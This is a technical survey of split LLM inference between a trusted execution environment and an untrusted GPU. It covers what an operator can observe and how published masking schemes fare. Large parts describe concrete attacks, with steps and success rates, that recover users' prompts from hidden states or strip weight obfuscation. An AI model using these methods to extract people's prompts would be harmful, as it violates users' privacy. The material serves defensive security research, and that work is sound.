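# Split inference between a trusted execution environment and an untrusted accelerator: what an honest-but-curious operator can observe

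## How a language model is divided between a trusted environment and an untrusted accelerator

Split inference runs a large language model on two pieces of hardware so that the machines' operator cannot directly read what users type. One is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory, by assumption, the operator cannot read. The other is an ordinary accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), where the operator can read everything. The prompt stays in the TEE, and the accelerator does much of the arithmetic on numbers that the TEE has disguised.

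Split inference is meant to protect a prompt during computation, which ordinary encryption does not do. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to the server and on the server's disks, but inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out. Anyone who controls an unprotected server can therefore copy the prompt out of memory while the model is answering. How far split inference prevents this depends on what the disguised numbers sent to the accelerator represent and how much they still reveal.

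### What a TEE protects

On a current Intel server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system inside a protected region of memory. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware encrypts that memory with keys that the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) never hold, and it detects attempts to corrupt, replay or remap the contents. Intel's older SGX protects a single process in a memory region of limited practical size. Confidential virtual machines can use several terabytes, according to *OTRO* (2026), which leaves ample room for a language model.

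Isolation is of little use to users who don't know which program is running inside the TEE, so remote attestation lets them check. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TEE signs a cryptographic hash of the code it is running, and the user checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificate and the hash against the code they expect. A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware is running a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. Code that logs every prompt can also be attested, so somebody has to have read the code. The proof also fails if the signing key leaks. The TEE.Fail attack, cited in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), demonstrates a separate problem, an attacker with a probe on the memory bus.

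Most TEEs are built into CPUs, which are slow at running language models. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran whole Llama 2 models inside CPU TEEs and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. Running without a GPU slows inference more, because a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units suited to multiplying large matrices. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues ran two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters entirely inside a TDX machine, inference took almost twice as long as when they sent the large multiplications to a GPU next to it.

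### One transformer layer

The example here is Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of d = 4,096 numbers for each. A prompt of n tokens becomes a matrix H with n rows and 4,096 columns. Each of the 32 layers takes in a matrix of this shape and outputs another. Each row of these matrices, the vector for one token at one layer, is called a hidden state.

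A layer first normalises its input by dividing each row by the row's root mean square and scaling each column by a learned number. Three weight matrices then turn the result, X, into queries, keys and values. Loosely, the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first. The model splits the 4,096 columns of queries, keys and values into 32 heads of 128 columns, and each head does its own matching.

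These projections don't encode word order, so rotary position encoding adds it by rotating pairs of numbers within each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. Each head then multiplies its queries by its keys to get one attention score for every pair of tokens, and the model masks the pairs in which a token would draw on a later one. Softmax exponentiates the remaining scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. The results from the 32 heads, placed side by side, again form an n × 4,096 matrix. The output projection mixes the heads together, and the layer adds the result to its input H.

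The feed-forward block treats every token separately. After a second normalisation, two weight matrices, gate and up, each widen the token's row to 11,008 numbers. The block applies a smooth nonlinear function to the gate output, multiplies the result by the up output entry by entry, and uses a third matrix, down, to narrow the row to 4,096 numbers again. Adding the result to the block's input gives the next layer's H. After the last layer, a final weight matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

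| Step | Computation | Shape of the result | Weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | X from H, row by row | n × 4,096 | none |
| Query, key, value projections | Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V | three of n × 4,096 | three of 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Rotary position encoding | rotates Q and K | two of n × 4,096 | none |
| Scores | QKᵀ/√128 in each head | 32 of n × n | none |
| Softmax | row by row | 32 of n × n | none |
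| Weighted sum | shares times V in each head | 32 of n × 128 | none |
| Output projection | joined heads times W_O | n × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Gate and up | normalised rows times W_gate and W_up | two of n × 11,008 | two of 4,096 × 11,008 |
| Nonlinear function and product | entry by entry | n × 11,008 | none |
| Down | times W_down | n × 4,096 | 11,008 × 4,096 |

The model goes through these steps in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, with all n rows in H. In decoding, it writes the response one token at a time, so H has a single row for each conversation, and that row's query is compared with the keys of all earlier tokens. The system stores the earlier tokens' keys and values in the key-value cache (KV cache) to avoid recomputing them at every step. For Llama-2-7B at 16-bit precision, the cache grows by half a megabyte per token. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee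 and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, because the hardware must read every weight and the cache from memory for each new token.

### Why the weight multiplications go out

Multiplying a row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). An appendix to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) totals the work for one token in one layer of Llama-2-7B. The four attention projections take about 67 million multiply-adds, and the three feed-forward matrices take about 135 million. Attention itself takes about 8,192 × L, where L is the number of tokens in the context, with half for the scores and half for the weighted sum.

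At L = 1,000, that makes 8 million for attention and 202 million for the weights, so attention is 4% of the total. At 4,096 tokens, the longest context Llama 2 was built for, attention reaches 14%. Attention and the weights require equal arithmetic near 24,700 tokens, or at roughly 49,000 for the larger Llama 3 70B, according to Belikov and Fedotov. The weights therefore dominate only for prompts of ordinary length. With 100,000 tokens of context in a model of these dimensions, attention would account for four-fifths of the arithmetic for the newest token.

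The TEE sends the weight multiplications to the accelerator partly because they involve so much computation. The weights are also the same for every user, so they can stay on the accelerator permanently while only the rows for the current tokens are transferred. And because multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear, the TEE can disguise the input and still recover the right output.

Attention lacks these advantages. Both factors in QKᵀ come from the prompt, so the TEE would have to disguise both. The results are also large. At n = 4,096, the 32 score matrices of one layer hold 537 million numbers, 32 times as many as H. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which is about checking a GPU's results, also reports that when attention is divided in the usual way, prefill moves data that grows with the square of the prompt's length, and long decoding runs repeatedly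 move cache entries between the GPU and the TEE.

Designs differ in which operations they move to the accelerator. Belikov and Fedotov move the query, key, value and output projections and keep the feed-forward block in the TEE. By their count, this offloads only a third of the weight arithmetic.

### Cover, send, multiply, return, uncover

Wherever exactly the model is divided, the exchange has the same form. The TEE applies a secret transform, the cover, to the matrix H that it wants multiplied, and sends the covered matrix U to the accelerator. The accelerator computes Y = UW and returns it. The TEE then removes the effect of the cover from Y to get HW, the same product it would have computed itself. It carries out the next nonlinear steps on the true values and covers the result afresh for the next multiplication.

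Two covers show why this works. If U = H + R for a random matrix R, then Y = HW + RW, and the TEE subtracts RW to get HW. If U = AH for a secret invertible matrix A, then Y = AHW, and the TEE multiplies by A⁻¹ on the left to get HW. There is no general shortcut like this for nonlinear steps. For instance, the root mean square of a row of H + R is not the sum of the root mean squares of the corresponding rows of H and R, so an accelerator that normalised the covered row would divide by the wrong number.

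The pattern goes back to Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019. As Batan Arachchige and colleagues recount, Slalom paired an Intel SGX enclave with an untrusted GPU, hid the inputs under additive random masks, and ran conventional neural networks. Its successors apply the idea to transformers.

Sending every weight multiplication in a layer to the accelerator takes four round trips, because queries, keys and values share one input and can go out together, as can gate and up. The model's 32 layers therefore need 128 round trips for each token of the response. Each token also moves about 66,000 numbers per layer in both directions combined. That is little data compared with the layer's 202 million multiply-adds, but moving it can still take a long time if the link is slow. Batan Arachchige and colleagues nearly doubled speed with the GPU in the same machine as the TEE.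 Belikov and Fedotov built a remote prototype on four consumer GPUs, one standing in for the trusted side, and throughput fell from 3,679 tokens a second to 669. The multiplications took under 2% of the accumulated time of the remote calls. They attribute the loss to unoptimised transport software, which is plausible, but they have not yet shown a fast version.

### The alternatives, and why ordinary GPUs stay in use

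A GPU with its own protected mode makes the split unnecessary. *OTRO* lists NVIDIA's H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 among the chips that have one, and Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building services on such hardware. The GPU starts up in a confidential state, the link to the CPU carries only encrypted data, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both chips pass attestation. Belikov and Fedotov note that some confidential GPUs leave the memory on the card unencrypted, so only isolation protects the data there.

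Protected mode is also slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces most of the slowdown on confidential Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA's recent generation, to the channel between CPU and GPU, where secure copies must run one at a time. During decoding, small allocation and copy operations ran 44 times slower. Changing one scheduling flag recovered 57% of the lost performance.

Running the whole model inside a CPU TEE is simpler still, and Chrapek and colleagues argue that it can be cheaper or more secure than using a confidential GPU. The CPU approach suits small models and modest traffic.

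Fully homomorphic encryption needs no trusted hardware on the server, because it allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at scale. It has since advanced, and *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 frameworks that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters from end to end under CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. Speed is still the difficulty. Belikov and Fedotov put the typical latency of cryptographic methods at more than a hundred times that of plain inference.

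*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work as split inference does, but protects the data with homomorphic encryption instead of a mask. The accelerator performs the projections and feed-forward multiplications on CKKS ciphertexts, while a CPU TEE decrypts the results, handles the nonlinear steps and the KV cache, and encrypts again. On a model of 0.6 billion parameters, a variant that processes the whole prompt inside the TEE cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 15 to 53 compared with direct homomorphic deployments. For Llama 3 8B, the projected reduction is about tenfold.

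Operators with access to confidential GPUs still use other GPUs because confidential ones are in short supply. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) cites the limited availability of confidential hardware as one reason why offloading to untrusted GPUs became the mainstream approach. Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO for a cluster with a few confidential H200s, which serve as the TEE, and a larger pool of L40S cards, which have no confidential mode. Serving every private request on the H200s alone would limit the throughput of the whole cluster. The privacy rules forbid plain hidden states on an L40S, so those cards can help with private requests only if the hidden states are masked.

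## The operator who knows the weights but not the prompt

The adversary in split inference is whoever runs the untrusted accelerator. This operator can read everything on the accelerator and knows the model, including its weights and tokenizer, and the rules by which the TEE and the accelerator exchange data. The operator does not know the prompt, the response or the random secrets that the TEE uses to disguise its data. Such an operator is usually called honest but curious, meaning that they carry out every multiplication correctly, then study the recorded data to work out what the user typed.

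### What the operator sees

The operator's view is everything the operator sees during a run or knew beforehand. Papers on three systems from 2026 describe it in nearly the same way. Belikov and Fedotov list it formally for GELO, which mixes the rows of H with a secret matrix. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, do the same for Talaria, which adds masks to the hidden states. Batan Arachchige and colleagues give no formal list for SpliTEE, which adds Gaussian noise, but they assume the attacker has all the model's parameters and everything the GPU receives or computes.

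| | GELO | Talaria | SpliTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered input | U = AH | Ê = E + M, at every layer | x + η |
| Weights | W | W | all parameters |
| Returned product | Y = UW | Ô = ÊW | everything computed on the GPU |
| Public facts about the cover | protocol details | M_pub, a matrix used to build the masks | distribution and scale of the noise |
| Sizes | rows and columns of each matrix | tensor shapes, prompt length, response length | visible from the data sent |

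E is Talaria's name for H, and x is one token's row. None of the three lists includes data arrival times, although an operator can easily log them. Belikov and Fedotov put timing and other side channels out of scope, as do Huang and colleagues.

Every version of the view includes the returned product Y, but Y adds no information because the operator can compute it from U and W, which it already has. All the information about the prompt therefore comes from the covered inputs, their sizes and their timing. If all the weight multiplications of Llama-2-7B are sent to the accelerator, each of the 128 round trips of prefill gives the operator another covered matrix that depends on the same prompt.

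### What the weights make possible

An operator who knows the weights can guess a prompt, run the same model on it and compare the result with what the TEE sent, instead of working backwards from hidden states to text. If the TEE sent plain hidden states, a correct guess matches them to within rounding error. If it sent obfuscated ones, the operator can still compare any property that the obfuscation leaves unchanged.

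According to *PermLLM* (2024), which describes a protocol that reveals shuffled intermediate values, an adversary with exponential computing power could enumerate every input until the values match. This is infeasible with no prior knowledge of the prompt, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. Vocabulary matching takes at most 320,000 trials for the same ten tokens, because a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the tokens after it and the operator can therefore guess one token at a time. The operator may also know most of the prompt already. If a clinic's software sends a fixed form in which only the diagnosis varies, and there are fifty possible diagnoses, fifty runs of the model cover every case.

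An operator who knows the weights can also generate unlimited training data for attacks. Batan Arachchige and colleagues ran 1,800 public texts through their own copy of the model, recorded the inputs that the GPU would receive, and trained a second language model to turn those inputs back into text. If the operator knows how the real inputs are obscured, they can obscure the training examples in the same way.

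Some older schemes fail outright once the weights are public. In STIP, a 2023 protocol, the user shuffles the columns of the input with a secret permutation π, and the server holds a weight matrix with its rows shuffled to match, W′ = πᵀW. Belikov and Fedotov point out that a server with the original W can match its rows to those of W′, recover π and unshuffle the prompt's data. KV-Shield, which permutes the attention weights to disguise the KV cache, has the same flaw.

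### Open weights and owned weights

An operator may know the weights because anyone can download them, as in GELO, or because it is the company that owns the model, as in Talaria and SpliTEE. The reason doesn't change what the operator can do to the prompt, but it affects the design of the cover, because a company that owns its model wants to keep the weights from the user.

SpliTEE puts a copy of the weights in the TEE and assumes the TEE will not reveal them. The TEE can then generate arbitrary noise and compute in advance what to subtract from the GPU's output.

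Talaria keeps the weights W out of the TEE because Huang and colleagues treat the user and the TEE as a single party. To remove a mask M from the result, the TEE needs MW, but it cannot compute MW without W or request it without showing M to the operator. Talaria therefore uses a public matrix M_pub with m rows. The accelerator computes M_pub W once and returns it. The TEE then builds each mask as a secret combination of the public rows, M = M_pvt M_pub, and computes the correction as M_pvt(M_pub W). The value of m must be smaller than the width d, because with d independent rows the user's side could solve for W. Hiding the weights from the user thus confines the masks to a subspace that the operator knows.

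It isn't clear that the restriction on m helps much. The TEE has both E and EW for every token it processes, and d linearly independent rows of E with their products are enough to solve for W, whatever the size of m. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and rely on the TEE's restricted, provider-approved software to keep those values from the user. But software that can keep E and EW from the user could presumably keep W from the user as well, as in SpliTEE. The masks would then not need the restriction, but the TEE would have to store the weights.

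### Similar adversaries with different aims

Much of the research on TEEs and untrusted GPUs is about stealing weights. In TEE-shielded partitioning, a company fine-tunes a public model on private data and ships it to users' devices. The device's owner already knows the prompt, but the weights are secret. A TEE on the device disguises the weights before the GPU uses them, and the owner, who is also honest but curious, tries to recover the originals.

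*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attacks schemes that only rescale and reorder the columns of a weight matrix. Fine-tuning changes a column's direction very little, so a thief can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction. The paper's proposed remedy, ArrowCloak, replaces each column w with pw + qv, where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column and v is one secret vector for the whole matrix, and then shuffles the columns. The TEE can correct the GPU's output with little computation, because it only has to multiply the input by v.

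ArrowCloak was broken after about a year. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that every disguised column contains a multiple of the same v, so v is the dominant direction of the matrix. Their attack finds v with a singular value decomposition, removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, matches what remains, and then estimates p and q. It needs no queries to the stolen model. Across six combinations of model and task, it recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden matches, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. Increasing the number of shared vectors to 512 reduced agreement to 48%, but the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, broke ArrowCloak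 in a different way, along with two other recent schemes.

These attacks don't recover prompts, but the weakness they exploit also applies to prompts. If the masks come from a small shared set, each masked vector can look random while the vectors together still form a pattern.

Another tenant on the same GPU is a weaker adversary than the operator. The tenant may be able to read memory that an earlier job left behind, and Belikov and Fedotov cite LeftoverLocals, a 2024 attack that reconstructed a language model's responses this way. Clearing memory between jobs stops the tenant but not an operator, who can read the memory while the job is running.

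Secure multi-party computation gives each of several servers a random-looking share of the data and assumes that the servers won't pool their shares. Split inference can't rely on this assumption because a single operator controls everything outside the TEE. Privacy can also depend heavily on who sees which values. *PermLLM* reveals its shuffled values to the user and not to the model provider, so enumerating inputs would only tell users their own prompts.

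An operator who returns wrong products to see how the TEE reacts is not honest in the sense used here. The case is less clear for an operator who signs up as an ordinary customer and sends prompts that are batched with someone else's. That operator computes everything correctly but knows some of H's rows. Belikov and Fedotov count this as a threat, and have the TEE mix many users' requests and watch for large numbers of repeated tokens.

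### What counts as a leak

The least an operator could achieve is to tell two prompts apart, and Huang and colleagues' formal goal is to prevent even that. For any two prompts with the same public metadata, such as prompt length and response length, the operator's views must be computationally indistinguishable. In the equivalent game, someone flips a coin to choose one of the two prompts, runs it and gives the view to the operator, who knows both candidates and guesses which one was run. The system is secure if no efficient algorithm guesses right noticeably more than half the time. The definition allows the lengths to leak.

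Detecting a known text is harder for the operator, who must work out whether a particular document contributed to a batch that may contain several people's requests. Belikov and Fedotov regard successful detection as a warning sign, not as evidence that anyone can reconstruct a prompt. That is fair, but detection alone would be enough for an employer who wants to know whether somebody pasted a confidential memo into a chatbot.

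The more ambitious goals are, in order, recovering the hidden states, recovering sensitive strings such as names or passwords, and recovering the whole prompt. An operator who can recover prompts can also tell two prompts apart, so a system that prevents the operator from telling prompts apart also prevents these stronger attacks. Preventing only full recovery is a much weaker guarantee, since the operator may still recover names or passwords.

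An operator can learn a sensitive fact without rebuilding hidden states or text, so the middle of this scale isn't strictly ordered. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests this on a Granite model that carries an internal state from token to token. The attacker saw a random 0.149% of that state, from conversations with people who were not in the training data. With this, the attacker identified a person's private condition in 69% of cases in one run and 83% in another, where guessing would give 25%. The attacker also identified which of several response rules the model had been told to follow, every time.

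Measures of full recovery can miss such leaks. Huang and colleagues report the share of tokens that an attacker reconstructs, and count anything above 40% as a plausible reconstruction, a threshold they take from *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025). Talaria reduces the average for prompts from 97.6% to 1.3%, but 1.3% of a 300-token prompt is about four tokens, and an average doesn't show whether they were commas or part of a password. A score can also overstate a leak. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues attacked their own masked data, about 13% of the tokens in the reconstructions also occurred in the real prompts, but the overlap between unrelated prompts was 22%.

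### Failed attacks and proofs

A failed attack shows that one algorithm did not work with one set of training data and settings, whereas a proof of indistinguishability covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Belikov and Fedotov tested GELO by training a neural network to recover individual hidden states from mixed batches. In one configuration the network scored 0.27, where chance is about 0.065. When they changed how the training procedure matched predictions to true states, without changing the data or the cover, the score rose to 0.41. All their near-chance results, which they cite as evidence that recovery fails, come from runs without the better combination of settings. The stronger covers may well prevent recovery even with those settings, but the published tests don't show that.

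SpliTEE adds noise with a standard deviation of Δ/ε to each coordinate, where Δ is an upper bound on the distance between any two token vectors, so a larger ε means less noise. At ε = 1, the trained attacker's reconstructions had a semantic similarity of about 5% to the real prompts. The similarity was only 6.6% at ε = 1,000, with a thousandth of the noise, but rose to 78% at ε = 2,500.

An ε of 1,000 is almost certainly not safe, even though the trained attacker recovered almost nothing at that noise level. Two tokens whose vectors are Δ/100 apart are separated by ten standard deviations of the noise, so an operator deciding between them by choosing the nearer one would be right more than 99.9999% of the time. The attack was on the first layer, where the input to the query, key and value projections depends only on the token, and the operator can compute that input for all 128,256 tokens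 in the model's vocabulary. Based on the formula for Δ, unrelated tokens should typically be at least Δ/100 apart. If so, a search for the nearest match would recover most of the prompt.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend ε = 1, so this doesn't break SpliTEE. But part of their privacy argument relies on failed attacks instead of proof. Each masked input reveals a little, and the privacy losses combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so three masked inputs in each of 28 layers would multiply the privacy parameter by about nine before the model generates any output. They leave this increase out of the stated guarantee on the grounds that counting it would require overwhelming noise and that their reconstruction attacks had negligible success.

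The security arguments for ArrowCloak and Talaria both have gaps. Wang and colleagues claimed a connection between ArrowCloak and Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. To base ArrowCloak's security on that hardness, they needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues explain that Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation in the form of a Learning with Errors problem, which proves little because many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard one. Talaria's bound assumes masks that fill the whole space, but the deployed masks do not, and its experiments test token recovery rather than distinguishing.

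Belikov and Fedotov say that they offer no cryptographic proof. They argue that U = AH doesn't determine H, because AR⁻¹ and RH give the same U for any invertible matrix R. The algebra is correct, but an operator with the weights can rule out nearly all of these alternatives, because RH is almost never a matrix that the model would produce from any text.

### Whether the operator would be honest

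The main argument for assuming honesty is that providers want to protect their reputation. Huang and colleagues argue that a cloud provider depends on its customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues call the assumption realistic for the same reason. The argument is sensible because a customer might detect wrong results but could find no trace of a provider copying data from its own GPU. A provider may well be tempted to copy data, yet deterred from tampering with results.

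But the deterrent works only if someone would notice the cheating. Attestation doesn't show that an ordinary GPU outside the TEE multiplied correctly, so Slalom had the TEE check the GPU's products. SpliTEE drops this check because it assumes an honest GPU, and Talaria leaves verifiable execution to future work. Because both systems assume honesty, they lack a check that would make cheating risky.

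Reputation also restrains only people who have one to lose. Batan Arachchige and colleagues cite government demands for data and leaks to malicious actors as reasons to protect prompts. An intruder who has taken over the GPU server doesn't care about the provider's reputation and can alter results as easily as read them. A government might order a provider to do the same and keep it secret.

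## What plain hidden states reveal

If a TEE sent hidden states to the accelerator undisguised, an operator who knew the model's weights could recover the prompt almost word for word, often within minutes, even though no single number in a hidden state corresponds to a word. Some systems that split one large model across many people's computers pass hidden states between machines this way.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

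Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe the most direct attack, vocabulary matching, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They develop it for plain hidden states, then extend it to shuffled ones.

Suppose the operator has recorded the n rows of H after some layer. The operator runs each token in the vocabulary through the model up to that layer as a one-token prompt and compares the results with the first recorded row. The matching token is the first token of the prompt. To find the second token, the operator appends each token in the vocabulary to the first, runs these two-token prompts, and compares their second rows with the second recorded row. The operator repeats this for each remaining token.

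This works only because no row depends on later tokens. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the first row would depend on the whole prompt.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. Vocabulary matching needs at most 100,000 × 50 = 5 million trials, or about 2.5 million if the right token is halfway through the list on average. Each trial takes little compute because the operator can keep the keys and values of the tokens already found and compute only the new token's row.

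For the query, key and value projections, the TEE would send the normalised rows X instead of H. The operator can record these rows and normalise the candidates in the same way.

### Inexact matches and the order of guessing

The operator can't require an exact match. A GPU rounds the result of each addition and may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so two runs of the same prompt give slightly different states. Thomas and colleagues therefore sum the absolute differences between two states over all coordinates and accept a token if the total is below a threshold ε. If no token qualifies, they take the one with the smallest total.

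A loose matching threshold could let through wrong tokens. If two tokens matched at every step and the operator couldn't tell which was right, a 50-token prompt would leave 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁵. The attack is practical only because hidden states are far enough apart that the right token is nearly always the only match.

To save time, Thomas and colleagues try likely tokens first. A language model, which they call the proposal model, ranks every token in the vocabulary by its probability given the text recovered so far. The attacked model can also serve as the proposal model. They find the right token after about 100 tries on average, or about 5,000 tries for a 50-token prompt. Together with a scheme for reusing keys and values, this ordering cut the time to recover such a prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

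Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose web texts from after both models' training cutoffs, so the proposal model couldn't have memorised them, and cut each text to at most 50 tokens. They tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts, evaluated on 1,000 others, and counted a prompt as recovered only if every token was right. For Gemma, the attack recovered all 1,000 prompts at each of the six layers they tried, from layer 1 to layer 26, the last. For Llama, it recovered all of them at layers 1, 6, 11 and 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

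The few failures occurred mostly because the search stopped too early. Where a text contained an unexpected line break, a hyphen or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high", the proposal model sometimes ranked a wrong token first, and the search accepted it because it fell within the threshold. The right token was usually even closer, so searching the whole vocabulary would have avoided most of these errors.

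Unusual text therefore takes longer to recover, but it can still be recovered. The proposal model can't predict a random password of 20 tokens, but trying every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each position takes at most 2 million trials. Responses should be easier to recover than prompts. The model chose each response token from its own predictions, so a copy of the same model will usually rank that token near the top.

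### Why different prompts give different states

Vocabulary matching would fail if different tokens often led to the same state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that different token sequences, which form a finite set of possible inputs, almost never lead to the same state. This holds even though parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for instance, maps a row and twice that row to practically the same output.

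Their theorem assumes a decoder-only model with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limited context length. The model's weights start at random values and then go through any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. With probability one, the mapping from prompts to the last token's hidden state is injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same state.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, because the model combines only operations with that property. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have no chance of hitting. (A curve on a sheet of paper is such a set, since it has no area.)

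To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights for which the two prompts produce different last states. If the prompts differ in their last token, they make the layers add nothing, so the last state is that token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they set an attention head to copy information from the first point of difference. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so random weights avoid all the collision sets. Training doesn't undo this because, outside another set of measure zero, a gradient step can't map a region of weights with volume to one without volume.

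The theorem guarantees that states differ, but not by how much, and it assumes exact real numbers. At a computer's finite precision, some prompts must share a last-token state. Each Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number there are about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible states. Its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of 3,900 tokens, about 10¹⁹⁹²¹. These collisions hardly matter to an operator who sees every row, because each step of vocabulary matching compares only 128,256 candidates.

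Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. They counted states less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the resulting states. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, this made more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

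Storing a model at low precision doesn't protect prompts either. With weights rounded to 4 bits, Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions, and they recovered all 50 test prompts from Mistral-7B and from Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which the operator can run too. Rounding the hidden states has more effect because it erases small differences between them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions with states rounded to 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

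Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt with an algorithm called SIPIT. Like the earlier attack by Thomas and colleagues, it works token by token, but it uses gradients instead of a proposal model's predictions to choose which candidates to try. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, a tenth of them random strings of tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. The published algorithm for the earlier attack also stops at the first acceptable match, although Nikolaou and colleagues criticise that attack for having to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. SIPIT does add a guarantee that it will recover the prompt whenever the error in each state is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that step.

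Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling users' text and should have the same legal duties as someone holding the text itself. This conclusion is hard to dispute for a model whose weights are public.

### Attacks that learn or optimise

An attacker without the weights can still recover most of a prompt. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Xinjian Luo, Ting Yu and Xiaokui Xiao) considers an attacker who hosts only the middle layers of a shared model. This attacker receives other people's hidden states and can also submit prompts as an ordinary user and record the states they produce.

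A hidden state mostly reflects its own token. In one experiment, changing "dog" to "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" changed the fourth state a great deal and the later ones only slightly. States for the same token in different sentences therefore form a cluster, and an attacker can train a classifier to identify the token from a single state. The classifier used was a six-layer neural network, and about 200 examples of each token were enough to train it. Because it processes each state separately, the length of the prompt doesn't matter and one mistake doesn't lead to others.

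The classifier identified more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested when its training texts resembled the victim's, but it did much worse on unfamiliar material. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia identified 98% of tokens in Wikipedia text but only 61% in a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens were absent from its training data. Adding training examples with the missing tokens placed at random positions in existing text closed most of the gap. When limited to one query per vocabulary token, a limit that an operator with the weights doesn't face, the classifier still exceeded 50% accuracy in early layers but did poorly in late ones.

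Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a language model to attack SpliTEE. Given undisguised inputs to the first layer, it produced reconstructions with a semantic similarity of about 80% to the originals. That figure understates the leak, because an operator with the weights could identify nearly every token exactly by looking up its first-layer input in a table of all possible inputs.

Recovering the prompt by optimisation requires the weights but no training texts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) starts with blank vectors in place of the prompt's token embeddings. It runs these through the known layers and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the distance between the resulting states and the recorded ones. It then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar.

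Gradient search works well near the start of the model, but by layer 8 the gradients reach magnitudes around 10¹² and the search goes wrong. For deeper layers, an improved attack builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors, which keeps the gradients manageable. It recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from hidden states in the middle of Llama-3-8B, with a token-overlap score of 87 out of 100. Its typical mistakes were close in meaning to the original words, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

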